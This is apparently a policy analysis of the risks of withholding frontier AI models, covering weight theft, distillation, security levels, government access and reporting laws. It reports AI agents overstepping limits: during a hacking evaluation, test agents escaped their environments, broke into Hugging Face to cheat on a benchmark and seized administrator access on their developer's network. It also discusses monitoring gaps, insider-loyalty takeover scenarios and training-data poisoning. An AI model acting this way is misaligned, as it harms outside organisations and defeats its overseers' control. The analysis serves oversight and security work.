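| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
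| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity, and staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly confirms that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face shut the agents out after two days, while OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in. By the time OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had contained the attack and begun to work out what had happened, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

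Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not realise how significant this was.

The agents were trying to cheat on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark, and they guessed that Hugging Face had the answers. Most already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the grading required more, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical. The intrusion fits METR's finding that agents overstep their limits to finish hard tasks and do not seem to be pursuing long-term power. It also shows that agents with a narrow aim can do serious damage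 to an outside company.

The incident happened during a safety evaluation, so it is not a simple argument for more testing before release. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability so that it could choose safeguards for release. To estimate the models' maximum ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop dangerous cyber activity (OpenAI, 2026).

Longer testing of this kind can put other people at risk because it gives an agent more time to look for a way out of the test environment. Evaluators have good reason to let models keep trying, since long runs measure an ability best. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved more ExploitGym tasks in six hours than in two. But OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident.

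A developer can reduce this danger without testing less. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Evaluators could remove tasks that have no solution, and developers could train models to stop when they are stuck. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring should not interfere much with the measurement, because a model can attempt the same tasks while staff watch for activity outside the test.

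OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The company first called it a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype for internal use only. No choice of release date would have changed what the model did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that rules that apply at release can miss such a model. The European Union's duty to report serious incidents, for example, applies only after a model goes on the market.

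GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, although OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the break-in. Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Early release had not made OpenAI's internal copies of Sol safe, because they ran without the protections in the customers' version. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A company can use such protections for most internal work without releasing the model.

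Withholding the model therefore did not cause this incident, but it could cause a similar one if a developer used a longer holding period to run more tests with the safeguards off. Any rule that requires longer testing should also require secure test environments and constant monitoring, or it may increase the harm it is meant to prevent.

An accident inside the company can also make the public wait longer. OpenAI locked away the prototype and paused part of the training for the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

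Outsiders investigated only part of what happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning signs in May and June, as well as most of the week in which agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

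METR has since collected 44 cases of large developers' agents defying users, escaping from tests or fabricating results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which would help them find out why a model misbehaved. They could not reliably learn this from a short visit or a public release.

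### Power in the hands of a few insiders

Even a model that does exactly what its users want can be dangerous if only a few people can use it. Stix and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress inside one company could let the company accumulate power without outsiders noticing, which could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. The company's executives might end up with hacking tools, business plans and political advice that no rival, regulator or journalist could match.

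In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland describes an extreme version in which an AI takes over on behalf of one person or a small group. As in a misaligned takeover, an internal model does the research and passes its aims on to more capable successors, but here somebody chose those aims. An ordinary check for misalignment could miss the problem, because the model would be doing what some of its developers intended.

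Both are warnings about future models, and neither includes an estimate of how likely the outcome is. But withholding affects this risk more directly than any of the other internal risks, because it gives insiders exclusive access to the model, and a longer hold prolongs that access. Whether harm follows depends on what they do with the model and on who can stop them.

Public release would give rivals, public agencies and civil society groups much of the same help. It would also show people what AI can do, so they could recognise a dangerous concentration of power earlier. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, while the public's models are months behind. Lifland thinks this secrecy contributes to the failure to act.

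But release would remove only part of the insiders' advantage. If ability doubles every three months, cutting the public's lag from six months to one would make the internal model about 1.3 times as capable as the public one, instead of four times. The developer would still have far more computing power, and its staff may also keep versions that refuse fewer requests. An executive with thousands of unrestricted agents would have a large advantage over a journalist with a subscription, even if both used the same underlying model.

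A limited release helps less than a public one, and its effect depends on who gets access. Lifland guesses that sharing a model with a few outside partners misses most of the benefits of public release. Project Glasswing gave roughly 200 organisations access to powerful hacking tools, so Anthropic was not the only user, but Anthropic chose the members. If a developer shared its best model only with the government, officials could check what the company was doing, but they could also use the model to strengthen their own position against courts, legislators or political opponents.

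Releasing a model to the public would do little to protect against a hidden loyalty to a few insiders. The model could behave normally with ordinary customers for years, and wide use would give it more opportunities to serve those insiders. Investigators would be more likely to find the loyalty in the company's training data and records, which the developer can share with them whether or not it has released the model.

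## Does a longer wait make theft more likely or more damaging?

A thief who copies a withheld model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on protecting model weights and found that, besides the weights, the thief would need only chips to run the model and a description of its structure, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. Building an equal model would cost far more. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, put the price of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion.

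### How the risk builds up

Suppose the chance of theft is the same every month, and call it *p*. Over *n* months,

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the monthly chance of theft, is 1%, the chance of theft rises from 1% over one month to about 5.9% over six. The 1% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

Thieves can still steal the weights after release, so the 5.9% is not risk added by delaying it. If the developer keeps the model for two years and the monthly chance of theft never changes, the total chance is about 21%, whether the public gets the model in the first month or the sixth.

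Delay does change what the thief gains. After release, a stolen copy is an unguarded version of something other people can rent. Before release, it gives the thief abilities that nobody else outside the company has. A longer hold leaves more months in which such a theft could happen, and it also makes the thief's lead over the public last longer. A theft at a random moment in an n-month hold comes, on average, n/2 months before release. When p is small, this gives

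expected months of lead for a thief ≈ p × n × n/2

At a 1% monthly chance of theft, the thief's expected lead is 0.045 months for a three-month hold and 0.18 months for a six-month hold. Doubling the hold quadruples the expected lead, so the developer would have to cut the monthly chance of theft by three quarters to keep the lead from growing. A rival can also end the thief's lead early by releasing an equally capable model.

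### What an unreleased model is worth to a thief

Delaney and Acharya argue that a country trying to catch up with the leading developers would have to steal models before release. A model that can do AI research is especially valuable, because the thief can use it to build better ones. They worry most about China, which could combine a stolen research model with plentiful energy and a willingness to build on a large scale.

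Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 gives some idea of how much a thief could gain. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scores only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Stealing Model 2 would therefore gain a thief only a few weeks in general capability, but might gain considerably more for one who wanted to build the next model. That advantage would last until somebody released an equally capable model.

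Victims would also be less prepared, because a bank has no reason to repair or disconnect software if only the developer and the thief know that a model can break it. Publishing what the model can do would warn the bank, but it would also tell thieves what they could steal.

### Secrecy as a defence

METR acknowledges that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some "security through obscurity". Thieves are less likely to look for something they have never heard of. This probably helps most against opportunists, since an intelligence agency can assume that leading developers all have better models than the ones they sell.

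Secrecy is also hard to maintain. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft material about Mythos in publicly accessible cloud storage, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model*. The drafts described a large improvement in coding and cybersecurity. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for only 30 days. The company announced the model 12 days later.

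A small group then got into Mythos Preview itself on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The members communicated through a private Discord channel, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's web address using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access in late April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that its core systems were affected.

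The group used a running copy of the model and did not take the weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access. A thief with the weights could have kept using the model. The intrusion is also a poor argument for quick public release, because it came through a contractor's systems and shows how much less protected a withheld model is when outside organisations can connect to it.

### No confirmed theft from the leading companies

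As of 5 December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, including those of Mythos Preview. RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These leaks, of models from Meta and the French company Mistral, became public in 2023 and early 2024.

Other known breaches were less serious. Delaney and Acharya describe a hacker who entered OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

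The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Criminals might advertise a stolen model or use it in ways that attract attention, but a government would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The public record therefore cannot provide a value for p, least of all for the attackers who would gain most from an unreleased model.

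### How release adds to the exposure

RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. The first three exist during a hold, and release can add the other two. Release may also bring in cloud companies, more data centres and more staff with some form of access. Some experts insisted that a developer must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

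Serving customers also makes it harder to isolate the model. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so one defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy two terabytes. A developer can set a much lower limit when only a few thousand staff use the model than when millions of customers do, though RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work.

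This advantage of holding is often smaller in practice. A withheld model that thousands of employees and agents use every day needs many connected machines, just as a public model does. A developer's internal network can also have serious weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

### Copying a model through its answers

Release also makes distillation easier. Distillation requires no break-in, but a rival needs a great many of the model's answers, and these are much easier to collect once the model is on sale.

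The evidence for this kind of copying is much stronger than the evidence for stolen weights. According to Just Security, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

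On 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. MeriTalk reports that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of these campaigns. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' judgement that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

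The accusers are American companies and agencies with an interest in slowing Chinese competitors, and the number of exchanges does not show how much ability the copies gained. The White House's own account suggests the gain was limited. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April that the copied models seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But they do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Kratsios also warned that distillation lets the copiers remove safeguards.

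A hold prevents large-scale distillation of the withheld model for as long as only trusted people can use it. Competitors can still distill other public models, so the benefit is greatest when the withheld model is well ahead of everything on sale. That is also when a theft of its weights would do the most damage. The hold therefore prevents a common form of copying that is only partial, but it makes weight theft, which is rare and copies the whole model, more harmful.

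### Theft of research secrets

A thief may want the methods used to build a model more than the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods were a year behind could steal the newer ones and get the same results with roughly a third of the computing power.

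Such secrets are harder to guard than model weights. A few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a casual conversation at a conference can reveal one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete method. Protecting them from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

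The release date has little effect on most of this risk, because employees know the methods whether or not customers can use the model. A long hold matters mainly if staff use the withheld model to discover new methods, since there would then be more worth stealing.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels, which developers and governments now use as a common measure. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

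| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
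| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights kept on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and that serving a model to customers at that level would take further research. Work on level 5 has since begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out initial requirements for data centres, and Nevo proposes a national programme to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

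Developers promise security more often than they specify a security level. METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) that 11 of 12 published company safety policies covered the security of model weights. Google said in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 had "been aligned with RAND SL2" (quoted by Delaney and Acharya).

Anthropic uses its own security scale. In May 2025 it narrowed its "ASL-3" standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, so the two standards were not equivalent. Anthropic's February 2026 policy covers insider threats and names RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

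The most recent estimate puts the companies lower than that. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The sources are anonymous. If they are right, the companies can keep out most criminals but cannot reliably keep out the governments that would gain most from an unreleased model.

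### Security before training

A developer can use a holding period to improve security, but this helps only if nobody has already stolen the model. Suppose three months of security work would cut the monthly chance of theft from 1% to 0.25%. If the developer trains the model first and does the work during the hold, the chance of theft in those three months is about 3%. If it does the work before training, the chance in the model's first three months is about 0.7%. Neither figure depends on when the developer releases the model.

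METR advises developers to secure model weights before building more powerful models, because training is much harder to reverse than public or internal use. Anthropic took this approach in November 2026, when it delayed a training run to work on security.

Securing the model early also protects it from tampering. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by inserting as few as 100 "poisoned" examples into its training data. An intruder who did this to a model that helps train others could affect those models too.

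Delaying training postpones the model's benefits as well as its risks, and it does much less good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a rival with weaker security. A few weeks is also too short for a company to move from level 3 to level 5 security. RAND expects some of the necessary changes, such as redesigning data centres, to take years.

If the model already exists, how the developer uses it matters more than its release date. A developer that neither sells the model nor runs it can move the weights to an isolated network, where they are much harder to steal. If the developer withholds the model from customers but lets thousands of employees and agents use it every day, it gives up most of that protection.

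## When do the public and governments find out?

People outside a developer can learn about a new model by using it, reading what the developer discloses, or examining a demonstration, meaning a finished piece of the model's work. A holding period keeps the public from using the model, but the developer can still describe it or show what it has done.

Users can ask a model whatever they like, so they find abilities and faults that nobody thought to test for. A disclosure contains only what the developer looked for and chose to publish. A demonstration proves that the model did something at least once, but the developer picks the example and can leave out the failures.

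### Does the public have to use a model to understand it?

In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland argues that full release does more than access for chosen partners to reveal a model's real capabilities and make society aware of them.

Releasing a model can reveal abilities that testing missed. OpenAI describes its test results for GPT-5.6 as a lower bound on the model's abilities, and millions of customers will try tasks that its testers did not. Seeing a model work may also motivate people more than reading its test results. For example, a teacher who watches a chatbot write a passable essay may take AI more seriously than one who reads about a benchmark score.

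The launch of ChatGPT fits the argument. Anthropic apparently had an equally capable model in May 2022, and it had no visible effect on public debate. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and within months governments around the world were discussing AI. But Anthropic had kept its model secret, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a well-supported announcement would have worked as well as a release.

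Lifland illustrates the danger of secrecy with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the public's models are months behind and only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving. The scenario makes the argument easy to picture but isn't evidence for it, because the events are invented. It also complicates the argument, because some officials know what is happening and still fail to act effectively. Telling a few people in government may do little good if nobody else knows enough to question their decisions.

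### Mythos Preview and the Riemann hypothesis

The US government responded to Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 with detailed benchmark results and an account of its hacking abilities. Until then, the Trump administration had opposed this kind of oversight, and on its first day in office it had scrapped a requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. The abilities of Mythos and of an OpenAI hacking model then caused concern in Washington, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to such models. Anthropic did not release Fable 5 to the public until a week later.

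Officials also began to judge other models against Mythos. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* says the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

So a government can change course before the public has tried a model, though this case doesn't show that an announcement alone is enough. The Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview, and the flaws they found in their own software gave officials a reason to believe Anthropic. Other events may also have contributed to the order. The government's reaction was also narrow, because the order sets its threshold by hacking ability, which Anthropic had chosen to emphasise.

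The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a purer demonstration. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An unreleased model produced the proof, but mathematicians could check it without using the model or trusting the company behind it. The proof shows what the model can do at its best, but much less about how often it fails or how it would behave with access to a company's computers.

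For some abilities, a good demonstration can be as convincing as public use. But developers have little reason to demonstrate their models' faults, so demonstrations are a poor way to learn about them.

### What the US government learns first

Axios reported that the White House had previewed GPT-5.6's abilities before the public release, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The administration asked for the model to be restricted before its launch, the first time it had made such a request of an American AI company.

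The US government was still building a formal process for getting access to models before release. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

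The 30 days therefore end at the limited release, not the public one. If a developer allowed the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview like the one for GPT-5.6, officials would have the model 43 days before ordinary customers. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

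The order only weakly ensures that officials will know about the most important internal models. Participation is voluntary. The access period is also counted back from a planned release, so it has no obvious starting date for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to release. And because the threshold depends on hacking ability, the order could fail to cover a model that greatly speeds up AI research but is unremarkable at hacking.

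The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took part in testing GPT-5.6, but the order does not name it. Under the order, the lead agencies consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, and the NSA decides which models to cover. CAISI's access comes from agreements with developers, which let it evaluate models before public release but are not a licensing system. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

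### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, two days after the agencies' deadline, the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not publish the document, the testing metrics or a date for companies to begin using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as Britain's AISI, which had lost early access to one of Anthropic's models in September.

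The secrecy also affects competition, because a small developer that cannot see the rules cannot plan a launch around them. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the rules.

Critics also doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as "voluntary" in name only. The law firm Spencer Fane makes a similar point about the export controls on Fable 5, which carried criminal penalties. The government imposed those controls under other powers, and the June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. But a company that has just seen a rival take its best model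 offline has good reason to agree to a government request.

Some secrecy is reasonable because, if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score low on them, and hostile states could learn what American officials worry about. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping those tests classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. That would still let Congress and the public see how the system works.

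Some parts of the government know more than others. The NSA may have tested a model that most members of Congress have never heard of. After the Fable 5 suspension and the OpenAI break-in, senators including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff demanded answers in a letter dated 3 August, the same day the White House announced that its unpublished framework was complete.

### California and New York

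State law gives outsiders firmer rights to information, though most of what developers must report about internal models is confidential. *California SB 53* (2025) sets rules for developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In the report, a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

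"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving it to METR for testing does not trigger the report. A programme like Project Glasswing probably does, because its partners use the model to repair their own software. The public can therefore get a report on a model that it cannot use. But the developer does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, no matter how long they use it.

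Some duties do apply to internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a general framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and the protection of unreleased weights. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but lawmakers changed the requirement to confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis.

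Three months is a long time compared with recent holding periods. If a developer reports at fixed intervals and starts using a model on a random day, then for a hold shorter than the interval,

chance that a report falls due during the hold = length of hold ÷ reporting interval

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If a report is due every 91 days, there is about a 46% chance that one falls due in that time, so officials relying on these summaries alone would more often than not receive none before the announcement. In *AI 2027*, the most important events take place in the last months of a single year, so officials might receive only one quarterly report during those months, or receive it too late.

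Even a timely report may not reveal much. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so a developer has considerable freedom to decide when use is no longer just experimental. As a safeguard, the law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

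New York's law is nearly identical but somewhat stricter. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants a different reporting schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give written notice. Large developers must also register every two years, identifying the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its internal models.

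New York's office may pass summaries about internal use to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows its officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but does not list these summaries. Federal officials might therefore learn more from New York than from California. However, New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not apply to a model that never leaves a developer's California offices.

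### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. By default, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, counts as posing "systemic risk". Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their risks and protect them from attackers. Companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply.

The main uncertainty is whether these duties apply before release. Kwon and Casper explain that the Act refers to general-purpose models only when a company places them "on the market". But a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the company's "own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal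 models would be covered, since they usually need tools and connections to company computers.

That reading is plausible but untested. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, calls the EU's coverage of internal use less clear-cut than that of the American laws. Kwon and Casper themselves expect that, for models that stay internal, regulators will mainly receive a general safety framework. The detailed model report, with test results and descriptions of abilities, is due when a model goes on the market. If the recital did bring internal models within the law, developers would presumably owe that report for them too.

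Sources also disagree about when the duty to report incidents begins. Under the code, companies should report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Kwon and Casper read this as applying throughout a model's life, but The Next Web's account of the Hugging Face break-in described the EU's reporting duty as starting only after release. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for the models inside them. A company could dispute whether an accident during training counts.

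| Duty | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, as Kwon and Casper read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | To the public, by the time outsiders can use it | Same | To the European AI Office, when it goes on the market |
| Information on internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Confidential summary to the new state office, normally every three months | Mainly a general safety framework |
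| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Within 2 to 15 days, for companies that signed the code |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Depends on severity |
| Yearly public summary of incidents | Starts in 2027 | Starts in 2028 | Not specified |

### Do release duties make developers wait longer?

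If releasing a model brings duties that internal use does not, a developer can postpone them by not releasing it. Lifland lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the rules that could delay public release. Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight focuses on release, the most capable systems may remain inside companies.

SB 53 gives developers little reason to withhold a model to avoid publishing a transparency report. They can publish the report on launch day without anyone's approval, and the kind of system card that leading developers already publish is enough. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so delaying a valuable product would probably cost more than writing the report. A developer that withheld the model would also still have to report on internal risks.

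The EU's more detailed reports could create a stronger incentive to delay release, especially if they are due only when a model goes on the European market. But a developer that wanted to postpone them could launch elsewhere first, which would delay access only for Europeans.

Government requests have a clearer effect. The GPT-5.6 preview kept the model from the public for 13 days, and the request to OpenAI concerned the model's release, not its use by staff. The June order could also lengthen a hold, depending on when the 30 days begin. If a developer plans six weeks of testing and gives officials the model at the start of the second week, the officials' 30 days end before testing does. If it waits until testing is over, its partners and customers wait an extra month.

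A ban on releasing models without approval would create the strongest incentive. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law that would bar developers from releasing models unless they comply with its evaluation programme. The ban would not affect a model that stayed inside the company. The developer would still have to take part in the programme, but officials might not know there was a model to ask for.

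Developers gave other reasons for the best-documented holds. Anthropic said it lacked strong enough safeguards for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI said the government had asked for the GPT-5.6 preview. This does not rule out an effect from reporting duties, because a company trying to avoid one would be unlikely to say so. For now, though, the claim that these duties encourage delay is useful as a warning to lawmakers but much weaker as an explanation of why developers have waited. Lawmakers can remove the incentive by requiring the same report when staff begin to rely on a model.

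### Reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a standard set of questions about internal models, covering their abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would start with four that seem to offer the most benefit at the least risk to the company:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
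- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

If a company answered the question about abilities, outsiders would learn directly about the gap between its internal and public models, instead of having to estimate it from scattered scores. The share of reviewed changes is just as useful. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, outsiders would learn that models had taken over much of the work of building their successors, even if the company had released nothing that year.

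Delaney and colleagues want developers to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They also want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. This would fix the timing problem with quarterly summaries, because the new model would trigger the report. But the company decides what counts as significant, and internal models can change a little every day, so a developer might never feel that any one change obliges it to report.

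Disclosure creates security risks that depend on the type of information. A description of how a company trains its models to behave well gives attackers little help, but the details of a monitoring system could show a thief, a dishonest employee or even a misaligned model how to avoid it. Publishing figures on computing power could also affect competition. If a company revealed that it had moved most of its chips to internal research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same.

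Both groups of researchers would therefore give different audiences different information. Charnock and colleagues suggest general summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could also give sensitive facts to auditors first and publish them after a short delay. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a confidential annex, because dishonest staff could use a list of the defences against them as a guide.

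Confidential access can lead to better safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American testing bodies non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing the same material could have helped attackers before the repairs were ready.

But confidential reports don't inform the public, and outsiders can't easily check either public or confidential reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody else can inspect the models. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later expose them. That may be too optimistic, because a company in a close race could benefit from a few months without scrutiny. Mandatory disclosure can also discourage a company from looking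 for problems it would have to report. Inspections like METR's work inside four companies would partly address these weaknesses, because the inspectors could look for problems themselves.

### Incidents that officials heard about late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government, which was responsible for the portal, did not learn of the breach until September, at least two months later (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

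The public and governments would not have found out sooner if the models had been released faster. Customers can see how a model answers their own questions, but not what agents are doing on the developer's behalf. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on sale two days earlier, but Hugging Face still could not tell who was attacking it.

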